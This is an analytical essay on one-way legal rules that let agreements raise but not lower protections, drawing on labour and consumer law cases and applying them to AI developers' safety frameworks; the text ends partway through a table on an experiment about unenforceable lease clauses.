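# One-way rules for AI safety: laws that let private agreements strengthen safeguards but not weaken them

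## Floors, ceilings and the three kinds of one-way rule

A one-way rule lets people depart from a legal standard only to give more protection. Under a minimum wage law, for example, an employer and a worker can agree on more than the minimum but not less. Legislatures have long used such rules in labour, consumer and environmental law. They could also use one for artificial intelligence, where a few companies write much of the safety policy for their own most capable models and can weaken it later. A one-way rule would let those companies, and the customers and partners they contract with, add to a legal minimum of safeguards without going below it.

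Instead of a one-way rule, Congress could set a single national standard that displaces stricter state rules, or a law could give legal protection to developers who follow an approved code. Arguments about which design is best are hard to follow without defining some terms, partly because lawyers use "floor" to mean several different things.

### Default, mandatory and one-way rules

Much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply unless the parties agree on something else. If a contract for the sale of goods does not set a payment date, American law makes payment due on delivery, but the parties can agree to thirty or ninety days instead. Mandatory rules apply even if the parties agree otherwise.

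Zamir and Ayres (2020), in *A Theory of Mandatory Rules*, sort mandatory rules by the departures they allow. Some allow none, as with standard fire-insurance policies. One fire can involve several owners and several insurers, and the claims are easier to settle if all the policies have the same terms. Other mandatory rules, which Zamir and Ayres call unidirectional, allow only departures that favour one party, such as the tenant or the employee. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, a federal statute on unpaid leave, works this way. If an employer's union contract or benefit plan grants more leave than the Act does, the employer must still provide it. Ungerer (2026), in *Default Rules*, starts from default rules instead and calls unidirectional rules semi-defaults, which he finds common in consumer protection. The choice of label matters little, since Zamir and Ayres treat the pure default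 and the absolutely mandatory rule as two ends of one spectrum.

A floor is a minimum level of protection, even when the law expresses it as a maximum number. Caps on interest rates and weekly hours are both floors, because they protect borrowers and workers. Zamir and Ayres call a limit on the length of non-compete clauses a "ceiling" because it is a maximum. In arguments about AI law, "ceiling" usually means a standard that nobody may make stricter. The non-compete limit is not a ceiling in that sense, because an employer can always ask for a shorter period or none.

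One-way rules partly answer the usual complaint that mandatory rules force one solution on people with different needs, because they let people change the terms in one direction. But it isn't always obvious which direction a change goes in. Zamir and Ayres imagine a law that makes the seller of a new home liable for defects for two years, provided the buyer reports each defect within four months of finding it. A contract then offers six years of liability but only two months to report. They think whether this is better for the buyer depends on why the law exists. The clause is probably allowed if the law is meant to shift value towards buyers, but probably not if it is meant to protect buyers who misjudge their own ability to meet a deadline.

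A safe harbour is a rule under which anyone who meets stated conditions automatically counts as complying with the law. Someone who stays outside it does not break the law by doing so, but may have to show compliance another way. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) gives law professor Susan Morse's example of E-Verify, the federal system for checking whether a new employee may work in the United States. An employee outside that safe harbour might produce a green card instead. The protection can also be partial. Zamir and Ayres cite federal guidelines that give mortgage lenders who follow them only a presumption that they properly checked the borrower's ability to repay.

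### Agreements, governments and time

The three kinds of one-way rule differ in what they compare. A non-derogation rule compares a private agreement with a statute. If a clause gives the protected person less than the statute requires, the clause is void, meaning a court treats it as having no effect. The rule does not stop the parties from agreeing on more.

Floor preemption involves comparing the laws of two governments. Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. Congress can write it expressly into a statute, or courts can infer it from the statute's structure and purpose, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes explain in *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress. With floor preemption, federal law displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also displaces stricter ones. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues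 that "ceiling" understates the difference and prefers "unitary federal choice", because such a law excludes every other choice a state might make. One House bill that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes would do this to state rules on AI model development for three years.

The leading statement of the floor idea comes from a dispute about pregnancy leave. Lillian Garland, a receptionist at a California savings bank, took leave in January 1982 and tried to return in April, but the bank had filled her job. California law required employers to grant up to four months of unpaid pregnancy leave and, in most cases, to take the employee back. The bank argued that federal discrimination law displaced this rule because federal law required employers to treat pregnant workers like other workers with disabilities, while California required special treatment. In *California Federal Savings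 v. Guerra* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Congress had built "a floor beneath which pregnancy disability benefits may not drop". Employers could also obey both laws, because California's law did not stop them from giving everyone else the same leave.

It helped that Congress had included a savings clause in the Civil Rights Act, a provision preserving state laws that didn't conflict with the Act. Adkins and colleagues point out that courts sometimes find implied preemption even when a statute's express preemption clause doesn't cover the state law, so a legislature that wants a floor would do well to state plainly that stricter state rules survive.

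An anti-backsliding rule compares a level of protection with the level that came before it, not with the statutory minimum. A firm that cuts its protection from three times the minimum to twice the minimum still meets the floor, but it breaks an anti-backsliding rule if one applies.

A law can contain any one of these without the others. American pension law is the clearest real example I can offer of a law that has the last kind but not the second.

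Federal law does not require private employers to offer pensions. But under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a plan generally cannot cut a benefit that a worker has already earned. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2004 when it ruled for Heinz, a retired construction worker. His pension plan had been paying him while he worked as a supervisor, but in 1998 it changed its terms so that any construction job would suspend payments, and it stopped paying him. ERISA also displaces most state laws that relate to benefit plans, including stricter ones, so it has an anti-backsliding rule without floor preemption.

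If a federal law gave buyers a week to return goods, allowed states to lengthen that period, and let buyers waive the right by contract, it would have floor preemption without non-derogation. A federal law would have only non-derogation if it set a minimum wage that no contract could undercut but barred states from setting a higher one.

### A minimum wage in four cases

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The minimum for an ordinary worker in a California town with no higher local rate has been $16.90 since January 2026, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Minimum Wage Frequently Asked Questions*.

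| Case | Non-derogation | Floor preemption | Anti-backsliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract at $20 | Allows it | No effect | No effect yet |
| Contract at $12 | Voids the wage term; the employer owes $16.90 | Keeps California's rate in force, which is why $12 is too low | No effect |
| State minimum of $16.90 against a federal $7.25 | Holds contracts to the state rate | Lets the state rate stand | Would matter only if the state later lowered its rate |
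| Employer raises pay from $16.90 to $20, then cuts it back | Allows the cut | No effect | Would forbid the cut, but wage law has no such rule |

The $12 contract is lawful under the federal minimum alone, but it fails because federal law allows California's higher minimum and California does not let workers waive it, even through a union agreement. Section 1194 of the state's labour code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, lets the worker sue for the difference despite having agreed to the lower wage. The difference is $4.90 an hour, or $196 for a forty-hour week, and the worker can also recover interest and legal fees. If Congress made $7.25 a ceiling on state minimum wages, the same contract would become lawful even if California kept its rule on waiver.

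People tend to get this wrong, but the federal wage statute allows an employer to cut an hourly rate as long as it stays at or above the minimum, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #70* (2019) confirms. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Relation to other laws* preserves higher state and local minimums and adds that nothing in the statute shall "justify" an employer in reducing a wage above the minimum. This is much weaker than an anti-backsliding rule, because it stops an employer from using the statute as an excuse for a cut but doesn't prohibit the cut itself. If the worker has a contract promising $20 for the year, the contract may block the cut.

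California has a small anti-backsliding rule for its minimum wage, though it applies to the rate the state sets rather than the wages employers pay. The minimum rises with inflation each year, by at most 3.5 percent, and does not fall when prices do. A later legislature could still amend the statute.

### Frontier developers and their promises

In AI law, the counterpart of the employer is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises as those with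 annual revenues above $500 million.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically covers which capabilities would count as dangerous, which safeguards apply when a model reaches them, and how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The statute now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose most of the thresholds and safeguards.

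The wage cases carry over fairly directly to AI safety. A customer contract that switches off a legally required safeguard is like the $12 wage. A state that requires more testing than Congress does is like California with its $16.90 minimum. A developer that promises a strong safeguard, finds it expensive and falls back to the legal minimum is like the employer that cuts pay from $20, and a non-derogation rule would not stop the developer from doing this.

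The comparison is weakest on who gets the protection. An underpaid worker is a party to the contract, knows roughly what the wage was and can sue. A safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons mostly protects people outside the contract, and the developer and its customers might both be happy to drop it. Zamir and Ayres think one-way rules are well suited to protecting people inside a contract, but that where outsiders are at risk it may be better to forbid departures in both directions. For AI that seems too strict in most cases, since outsiders rarely lose from an extra safeguard. They sometimes do, though, as when a model refuses every question about software vulnerabilities, including those from people trying to fix them.

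## The case for a floor no contract can lower: labour law

From late 1938 to August 1940, a night watchman named O'Neil guarded an office building owned by the Brooklyn Savings Bank, which never paid him for overtime. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal statute on wages and hours, the bank owed him one and a half times his usual rate for each hour above forty-four a week, and above forty-two in the second year. The bank may not have known this at the time, because the Supreme Court did not confirm until 1942 that the Act covered operators of buildings like this one. The bank then worked out what it owed, and in November 1942 it offered O'Neil a cheque for $423.16 if he gave up all his rights under the Act. He signed the release and took the money.

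The Act also entitled him to liquidated damages for late payment, a fixed sum equal to the unpaid wages. The cheque included none, so O'Neil sued for them. The trial court dismissed his claim, partly because of the release, but New York's higher courts ruled for him. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for him in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), with three justices dissenting.

### Why the signature didn't count

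The Court's reasons are still about the best short case for non-derogation. First, Congress had passed the Act because the lowest-paid workers lacked the bargaining power to secure a living wage. Someone too weak to refuse a low wage probably can't refuse a release either. Underpayment makes this worse, since a worker who is short of money will find it hard to turn down a cheque today and wait for a larger one after a lawsuit.

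Low wages also affected people outside the contract. Congress thought such wages endangered national health and the free movement of goods between states. The Court therefore treated O'Neil's claim as a private right that served a public purpose, and held that he could not waive it if the waiver would defeat that purpose.

Competition was another reason for the floor. If workers could waive their claims, an employer whose workers readily did so would have lower costs than a rival whose workers refused. The rival might be willing to pay overtime if everyone else did, but without a floor it would have to cut pay or lose business.

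The Court was also worried about enforcement. In 1945 the government could not sue for a worker's unpaid wages, so the Act relied on workers to sue. If employers could buy releases by paying only the overdue wages, those who broke the law would usually just pay the same wages late.

The argument from bargaining power is fairly weak for frontier AI developers, since many of their customers are large companies or governments. The arguments about outsiders and competition are much stronger. Most safeguards protect people outside the contract, and a developer that refused to drop a safeguard might lose a customer to one that agreed.

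The dissent in O'Neil made a serious argument that workers could waive liquidated damages. Chief Justice Stone accepted that a worker couldn't waive the minimum wage or overtime pay. But Congress had made it a crime to withhold those wages wilfully, and had attached no such penalty to withholding liquidated damages. He inferred that the damages were an ordinary private claim, which a person may give up. The majority replied that Congress had no need to criminalise the non-payment of damages that workers could collect themselves. A clause against waivers in the Act would have avoided the dispute. Earlier versions of the bill had one, but a committee of the two houses removed it without giving a reason.

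The Court decided a similar case on the same day. A box-factory worker had accepted $500 and signed a release, although he and his employer both knew the employer owed him more. The wages alone came to $776.05. All nine justices treated that release as void.

Neither case involved a genuine dispute about what the employer owed, and the Court left open whether an employer and its workers could settle such a dispute. A complete ban would be odd, since every argument over an hour of overtime would then need a judgment. In *Lynn's Food Stores, Inc. v. United States* (1982), a federal appeals court held that back-wage claims could be settled only if the Department of Labor supervised the settlement or a court approved it. The employer had offered about fourteen workers a total of $1,000, although the Department had calculated that it owed them more than $10,000. Another federal appeals court was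 less strict in 2012 and enforced a private settlement of a genuine dispute over hours.

### Can a union agree to less?

Unions exist largely to fix the imbalance of bargaining power, so perhaps a union should be able to accept terms that a single worker can't. The Supreme Court faced a version of this question in *Barrentine v. Arkansas-Best Freight System, Inc.* (1981). Truck drivers in Little Rock had to inspect their trucks before each trip and take any that failed to the company's repair shop. When a truck failed, this took fifteen to thirty minutes, which the company didn't pay for. The union brought a complaint to a committee of three union and three company representatives, whose decisions were final under the union's contract. The committee rejected it without explanation.

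The Court let the drivers sue under the Act anyway. It reasoned that a union tries to get the best deal for its members as a whole, so it might in good faith give up a few drivers' overtime for something the rest value more. The committee's job was to apply the contract rather than the statute, and it probably had no power to award liquidated damages.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, agreed that neither a worker nor a union could waive the minimum wage, but he thought that choosing a cheaper forum for wage disputes was different from waiving the wage itself. His view has since gained support. In 2009 the Court held in 14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett that a union contract could send members' age-discrimination claims to arbitration instead of court.

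FedEx later tried to use a contract to shorten the Act's deadline for suing. Margaret Boaz had signed a job application in 1997 that gave her six months to bring any legal claim, while the Act allows two years, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully. When she sued for overtime and equal pay, FedEx argued that the deadline was only procedural and that 14 Penn Plaza had narrowed Barrentine. The trial court agreed. The *Brief for the Secretary of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* argued instead that a shorter deadline would in effect stop workers from using rights they couldn't waive, and would eliminate the extra year for wilful violations. The appeals court ruled for Boaz in 2013.

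Developers would probably use the same tactic against an AI law with a non-derogation rule. A contract could preserve a developer's duty to test its model, but give customers only a month to report a failure or forbid them to report it to a regulator. If the rule protects only the duty, clauses like these could make that duty largely ineffective.

### Writing the rule down

British law spells out most of what the American courts had to infer. Section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any agreement void "in so far as" it purports to exclude or limit the Act, or to stop someone from bringing a claim under it. The rest of the contract survives, including any terms more generous than the Act requires. The *National Minimum Wage Act 1998* has the same rule.

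Section 203 also lets a worker settle a claim with the help of an official conciliator. Otherwise the settlement must be in writing and concern a particular dispute, and the worker must first get advice from an independent adviser who is insured against claims over bad advice and isn't acting for the employer. O'Neil's release would have failed this test on his own account of events. He heard from a third person that the bank had some money for him, went to its office, and took the cheque without discussing what the bank owed him.

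In Germany the best-known one-way rule compares a worker's contract with a union agreement, not with a statute. As Fornasier explains in *Collective Bargaining in Germany and its Interaction with State Legislation*, a union agreement applies directly to employers and workers who belong to the organisations that signed it. Under section 4(3) of the Collective Agreements Act, an individual contract may depart from that agreement only if the departure favours the worker or the agreement itself allows it. If the union rate is €20 an hour, a contract can set €22 but not €18. The Federal Labour Court treats this favourability principle as general, so union agreements and individual contracts can both improve on a statute. It's harder to say what counts as an improvement when a contract offers higher pay but less holiday.

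The court has also stopped people from getting around the rule. In one case, a union agreement gave workers certain benefits only if their individual contracts adopted whatever union agreements applied to the employer at the time. The court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2020) held that this condition bypassed both the direct effect of union agreements and the favourability principle. A worker with better individual terms might have had to give them up to get the benefits.

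Germany has a strong favourability principle, yet its law sometimes blocks improvements for workers to protect the unions that set the standards. Works councils, which employees elect at each workplace, can also make agreements with the employer. But they generally can't regulate anything that union agreements in the industry already cover, even to give workers more. Lawmakers wanted to keep works councils from becoming rivals to the unions, which are independent of the employer and can strike.

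The American wage statute treats overlapping laws more simply. The U.S. Code preserves states' higher minimum wages, shorter limits on the working week and stricter rules on child labour. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer whose staff already work less than the federal limit also can't use the statute to justify longer hours.

### Where the law lets agreements go lower

The biggest European exception is for working time. EU law limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime, but member states can let individual workers agree to more. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) sets out the conditions. The worker must give free and informed consent in advance, and the employer can't punish anyone who refuses. The employer must also keep records of those who work longer hours, and the authorities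 can restrict those hours. Fifteen member states used this opt-out in 2023, and eleven confined it to jobs with a lot of on-call time, such as hospital work.

Britain, then an EU member, used the opt-out much more freely. *The Impact of the Working Time Regulations on the UK labour market* (2014), a review by the government's business department, BIS, reported that about a third of workplaces had at least one worker who had opted out, and that in 15% of workplaces everyone had. Ministers defended the opt-out as giving workers choice and employers flexibility. In a government study that a minister cited in Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary debates, 55% of employers said that workload and business needs made it hard to cut hours. The next most common worry was that staff might resist.

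There is some evidence that they would have. According to BIS, most people working more than 48 hours didn't want to work less if it meant less pay, and about half had worked such hours for under a year at a stretch. Unions give this sort of consent less weight, and in *Commission analyses reveal gaps in working time protection* the European public service unions' federation called for an end to the individual opt-out, especially for health and emergency workers. Research for the British government found only one organisation, a utility company, where workers felt pressed to sign the opt-out. But Eurofound, the EU agency that reported this research, also noted that employers had realised they could mostly keep their existing hours by getting workers to consent.

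Even so, the limit may have had some effect. BIS found that the number of employees working more than 48 hours a week fell by 15% between 1997 and 2013. Hours were falling in other rich countries too, but BIS attributed part of the drop to the regulations, because transport workers did not show the same trend until the rules covered them several years later. This evidence is suggestive at best, since transport differs from other work in many ways, and BIS wrote for a government that wanted to keep the opt-out.

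BIS also set out the economic case for limiting working hours, which helps to show when an opt-out makes sense. Workers may underestimate the harm to their health, they may have few other employers to choose from, or their long hours may harm other people. Informed consent partly addresses the first problem and does little about the second. It does nothing about the third, because the people harmed, such as a tired surgeon's patients, haven't consented. Similarly, a customer's consent would not be a good reason to let an AI developer drop a safeguard that protects other people.

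#### German opening clauses

Germany lets employers and workers' representatives agree to terms below the usual floor in two ways, both under provisions that lawyers call opening clauses. Some of these clauses are in union agreements. An industry-wide agreement, for example, might let a struggling firm and its works council agree on lower pay. Ellguth and colleagues (2014) note that such clauses have moved part of wage bargaining from the industry to the workplace. Other opening clauses are in statutes, and let unions and employers agree on less than the statute would otherwise require.

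Employers want these clauses because one standard rarely suits a whole industry, and because a temporary cut may save a firm from layoffs or closure. Fornasier finds this argument persuasive for working time. German law normally limits the working day to eight hours, or ten if the average stays at eight. Because firefighters and paramedics spend much of a shift waiting, the limit suits them poorly, and a union agreement can allow longer days. Even then, weekly hours must average no more than 48, and anyone who works more than twelve hours in a day must then get eleven hours of rest.

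There is also some evidence that firm-level concessions do no harm. Addison and colleagues studied German company pacts, in which workers typically give up some pay or flexibility in return for job security. They compared workplaces that adopted a pact with workplaces that negotiated over one but failed to agree, a better comparison group than firms that never needed a pact. They found no negative effects on wages, jobs, productivity or the firm's survival, and some positive effects on wages and productivity. But firms where talks broke down may well have already had worse labour relations, so the pacts may not explain all of the difference.

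Agency work shows how an opening clause can defeat the rule it qualifies. German law entitled temporary agency workers to the same pay as regular staff, unless a union agreement set a lower rate. Lawmakers meant this exception for special cases, but agencies made such agreements with small unions that had few members among these workers, then copied the terms into non-members' contracts. Fornasier cites an estimate that about 95% of agency workers lost the right to equal pay, and a 2010 study that found agency workers earned around 20% less than comparable regular staff.

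Because union agreements could reduce workers' legal protection, the agencies had good reason to look for the weakest union they could find. They would have gained little from a weak union if agreements could only improve on the law. German courts responded by looking harder at whether such unions were strong and independent enough to bargain, and since 2017 the law has generally limited lower pay for agency workers to their first nine months in a job. When parliament created a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour from 2015, the only exception it allowed for union agreements was a transitional one for some existing agreements.

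An AI law that let an industry body or an auditor approve weaker safeguards would have the same problem if developers could choose which one to use.

#### The French reforms

In France, a 2016 law gave company agreements priority over industry agreements on working time. A company agreement could now set an overtime premium as low as 10%, even if the industry agreement required 25%. In 2017 the government extended this priority to most subjects. Industry agreements kept control of thirteen subjects, including minimum pay scales and job classifications, unless the company offered guarantees at least as good. On four more, including some rules on dangerous work, an industry agreement could forbid weaker company terms.

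The reforms lowered a floor that unions and employers had negotiated, but the statutory minimum wage still applied to everyone. Employers' groups had long argued that industry agreements suited large firms better than small ones, and that people inside a company knew best which trade-offs it needed. Opponents in the unions expected firms to compete by cutting working conditions.

Fornasier describes the German version of that fear. An industry-wide agreement works a bit like a cartel because it stops firms from undercutting each other on pay, though they can still offer more to attract good staff. When one firm leaves the agreement and cuts its labour costs, its competitors come under pressure to leave too. In western Germany, the share of jobs under a union agreement fell from over 75% in 1998 to 60% in 2013. Firms leaving industry agreements contributed to this, but union membership was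 also falling, and it's hard to tell how much each mattered.

### Protection above the minimum

EU labour directives mostly set minimum protections, and member states may usually go further. The AI Act likewise allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. But two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice show that protection above the minimum can be less legally secure than the minimum.

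In the first, Alemo-Herron v Parkwood Leisure (2013), a London council had transferred its leisure services to a private company, and the business later passed to another, Parkwood. The workers' contracts promised them whatever pay a national body of public employers and unions agreed from time to time. As a private company, Parkwood had no seat on that body. EU law required a new owner to honour existing terms and let member states adopt rules more favourable to workers. But the Court held that Britain couldn't bind Parkwood to pay deals made after the transfer, because binding it to deals it had no say in would undermine its freedom to conduct a business.

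Many labour lawyers criticised the judgment for turning a directive that protects workers into a limit on their protection. An AI developer that buys another might use the same logic to argue that it shouldn't be bound by a safety code that will keep changing and that it has no part in writing. The argument would be much weaker against a fixed promise that the buyer could read before the sale.

The second ruling, TSN (2019), concerned Finland. EU law guarantees four weeks of paid holiday a year, and workers who fall ill during those weeks can take them later. Finnish union agreements gave some workers more than four weeks, but did not let them postpone all of the extra days if they fell ill. The Court accepted this because the EU right to paid leave covered only the four weeks. Beyond that, Finland and its unions could set their own conditions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not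 apply to the extra days either, because Finland was not implementing EU law when it granted them.

TSN lets people attach conditions to extra protections they offer, which probably makes them more willing to offer them, but the extra protections can also be much easier to lose. A frontier developer that promised twice the legally required testing could attach conditions to the testing beyond the legal minimum, unless the law said otherwise.

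### What the evidence can tell us

Good evidence on non-derogation itself is scarce because hardly any modern state has a minimum wage that workers can sign away. German agency work is probably the closest comparison, and there the waivable right almost disappeared. Studies that compare states with higher and lower minimum wages instead test whether a floor destroys the jobs it is meant to improve and whether it affects anyone who already earns more.

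The most obvious objection to a wage floor is that some people would rather have a job at $12 an hour than no job at $16.90. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz and three co-authors tested whether raising the minimum wage reduces the number of low-wage jobs. They counted jobs at each wage level before and after 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016, and compared the changes with those in states that had no increase. Jobs below the new minimum disappeared, but about as many appeared at or just above it, and the total number of low-wage jobs barely changed over the next five years. The increases were moderate, so this doesn't show that a very high floor would be harmless.

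They also found wage gains for workers who already earned more than the new minimum. These spillovers reached workers earning up to about $3 an hour above it and made up around 40% of the total wage increase. This is some evidence against the worry that employers treat a floor as the right amount to pay, since many seem to raise other wages to keep a gap between them and the minimum.

David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith had been more doubtful in 2016, in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality over Three Decades*. Using data from 1979 to 2012, they found that the minimum wage reduced inequality among lower-paid workers, but by much less than earlier research had suggested. They couldn't rule out that the apparent spillovers came from errors in the survey. If some people who earn exactly the minimum report a little more, raising the minimum will also raise reported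 wages just above it, even if employers pay those workers only the new minimum. The effect on jobs therefore looks better established than the spillovers. Wages may also be a poor guide to safeguards, because employers keep pay gaps largely to retain and motivate staff, and a developer has no such reason to stay a fixed distance above a testing requirement.

A floor also has to be enforced. In 2017, David Cooper and Teresa Kroeger of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to the labour movement, used survey data from the ten most populous US states to compare workers' reported pay with the minimum wage that applied to them. They estimated that each year about 2.4 million workers, or 17% of eligible low-wage workers, earned less than the law required and together lost more than $8 billion. Errors in reported pay, which also affect the research on spillovers, could make these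 figures too high or too low.

Even if the true figure were half as large, many workers would still be earning less than a floor that no contract can lower. A rule that relied on victims to sue would probably catch even fewer violations in AI, because people put at risk by a missing safeguard usually won't know that the developer left it out.

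## Consumer law: void terms and what they do in practice

Workers usually know what their job pays, but consumers often haven't read the contract and couldn't change it anyway, because the seller uses the same form for everyone. Legislatures have responded with statutes that void certain clauses in consumer contracts. But many sellers and landlords leave those clauses in their forms, and there is now good evidence that people obey them.

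### How a statute removes a clause

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (*Council Directive 93/13/EEC*, EUR-Lex, 1993) covers clauses in consumer contracts that the parties did not negotiate individually. Such a clause is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes "a significant imbalance" between the parties at the consumer's expense. An annex gives seventeen examples of clauses that may be unfair, including one that lets the seller change the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract. Courts can't apply this test to the price or the main thing sold if the contract states them plainly.

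An unfair clause does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still binds both sides if it can continue without the clause. Suppose a gym's standard contract excludes the gym's liability for injuries caused by its broken equipment. If a court finds the clause unfair, an injured member can sue but remains a member and still owes the monthly fee.

Section 31 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* uses a list instead of a general test, so the buyer doesn't have to prove any imbalance. Goods must be of satisfactory quality, fit for their purpose and as described, among other things, and a trader can't exclude or restrict its liability if they aren't. The section also covers indirect restrictions, such as an onerous condition on getting a refund, a penalty for pursuing a claim, or a change in the rules of evidence. Similar wording in an AI law could rule out tactics like FedEx's shortened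 deadline. Section 31 does allow written agreements to send disputes to arbitration.

Both laws can also still apply when a trader chooses foreign law for the contract, if the contract has a close connection with the EU or the UK. If an AI law lacked such a provision, a frontier developer with customers in many countries could avoid it by choosing foreign law.

After striking out a clause, a court must decide what, if anything, replaces it. Section 31 removes a clause only "to the extent that" it reduces the buyer's protection, so the trader still gets the most favourable terms the law allows. The Directive can be harsher on traders. In Banco Español de Crédito (2012), the EU's Court of Justice considered a car loan that charged 29% interest on late payments. It held that if the rate was unfair, a Spanish court could not lower it to a fair one. Otherwise, a bank would risk only a reduction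 to a fair rate and would have little reason to stop charging unfair ones.

#### Warranties in American law

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose sales rules nearly every American state has adopted, a merchant's goods come by default with an implied warranty that they are fit for ordinary use. But the seller can usually remove this warranty by selling the goods "as is", according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*. Some states, including Massachusetts, restrict this for consumer goods.

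The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal statute of 1975, turns the default into a mandatory minimum for some sales. Under the U.S. Code section *Implied warranties* (2023), a supplier can't disclaim implied warranties if it gives the consumer a written warranty or sells the consumer a service contract within ninety days of the sale. Any such disclaimer is ineffective under state law too. The supplier can often limit how long the implied warranties last, but only to the duration of a written warranty of reasonable length, and the limit must be fair, clear and prominent.

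A shop that sells a fridge with a one-year written warranty must also guarantee its basic quality, usually for at least that year. Congress wanted to stop sellers from offering impressive-looking warranties that took away more protection than they gave. But a shop can avoid this requirement by giving no written warranty and selling the fridge "as is" in states that allow it. An AI law that applied only to developers who had published a safety framework would have the same weakness.

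### Minimum and maximum harmonisation

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Some directives, including the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, use minimum harmonisation, which means a member state may be stricter than the directive but not weaker. A state can, for example, extend the fairness test to prices or to clauses that the parties negotiated, although it must notify the European Commission. The choice of minimum harmonisation was partly practical, because national laws at the time allowed "only partial harmonization", according to the preamble in EU Monitor's *Directive 1993/13* (1993).

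Under maximum harmonisation, a member state's law may be neither weaker nor stricter than the directive. Most of the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 works this way. It gives buyers fourteen days to withdraw from most online purchases. France can't require thirty days for an ordinary online purchase. A French shop can offer thirty, because the directive lets traders promise more than it requires, but it can't offer ten. Maximum harmonisation therefore stops governments from setting stricter rules, much like the strictest kind of US preemption, but traders still face a one-way rule.

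The Commission proposed this approach in 2008. Earlier directives had mostly set minimums, and member states had added to them in different ways, so a trader selling across the EU had to check up to twenty-seven sets of rules. The Commission argued that this burden was heaviest for small firms and kept many of them from selling abroad. It also thought consumers would buy more from other countries if they knew their rights were the same everywhere. Its original proposal would also have covered unfair terms and faulty goods.

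Consumer groups and many academics replied that a single standard would lower protection in the countries that had gone furthest. British buyers who acted promptly could return faulty goods for a full refund, while the proposal would generally have let the seller try a repair or replacement first. Critics also doubted that differences in contract law explained why people bought from sellers in their own country, since language, delivery and the difficulty of getting money back from a distant seller mattered too. They added that a country that noticed a new abuse would have to wait for the whole EU to act. The critics largely won on unfair terms, where the 2011 directive kept minimum harmonisation and added only the duty to notify the Commission of stricter rules.

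I find the Commission's argument about cost less persuasive for frontier AI than for small shops, because the few companies that train the most capable models can afford lawyers in several countries. The argument about waiting is more persuasive for AI, since new risks can appear faster than a large legislature can amend a statute.

### Void clauses in Boston leases

Massachusetts landlords must keep rented homes fit to live in, and a lease can't remove this duty. Furth-Matzkin (2017), in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, compared seventy leases from the Boston area with the state's law. Fifty-one of them, or 73%, had at least one unenforceable clause, as Florencia Marotta-Wurgler reports in a review for Jotwell. Some of these clauses made tenants responsible for repairs that the law assigns to landlords. Sixty-five leases had at least one misleading clause. Furth-Matzkin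 also looked for twenty-six provisions on tenants' rights and landlords' duties, and no lease included more than seven of them.

The sample was small, and many of the leases came from students, so 73% may not be typical. But unenforceable clauses were also common in a much larger study, *Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2022), which covered about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases between 2005 and 2019. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that more than half of the leases not covered by subsidised-housing rules had such a clause. These clauses were more common in leases for expensive homes in richer parts of the city, so having more money doesn't seem to protect tenants from them.

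Some landlords probably don't know the law. Many use a form that someone else wrote, and in Philadelphia a small number of drafters supplied forms to a growing number of landlords. But ignorance can't explain everything. Wilf-Townsend cites research by Edward Cheng and two co-authors on liability waivers, clauses in which a customer gives up the right to sue over an injury. They found that businesses often kept using their own waivers after a court had refused to enforce them.

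### Why people obey them

A void clause does harm mainly when people read it. Few people read a contract before signing, but they may look at it when something goes wrong. In Furth-Matzkin's survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had experienced a problem with their rental said the problem had led them to look at their lease.

Furth-Matzkin then ran three experiments, reported in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019). Participants from Massachusetts read and signed a lease for an imaginary flat in Boston. One version disclaimed the landlord's liability for damage caused by the landlord's negligence, a term that is void under state law. Another correctly stated that the landlord was liable, and a third didn't mention the subject. Participants then learned that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about it, and that the rain had ruined their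 television. A repair would cost $200.

| Result | Void disclaimer | No clause | Correct clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage themselves (397 people) | 23% | 16% | 2% |
| Would contact the landlord (same 397 people) | 42% | 48% | 71% |
| Thought the landlord had to pay, when offered $2 for the right answer (105 people) | 32% | 72% | 89% |
| Would pay themselves, told nothing about the law (405 people, shared with the next row) | 22% | 13% | 3% |
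| Would pay themselves, after being told the law | 5% | 3% | 2% |

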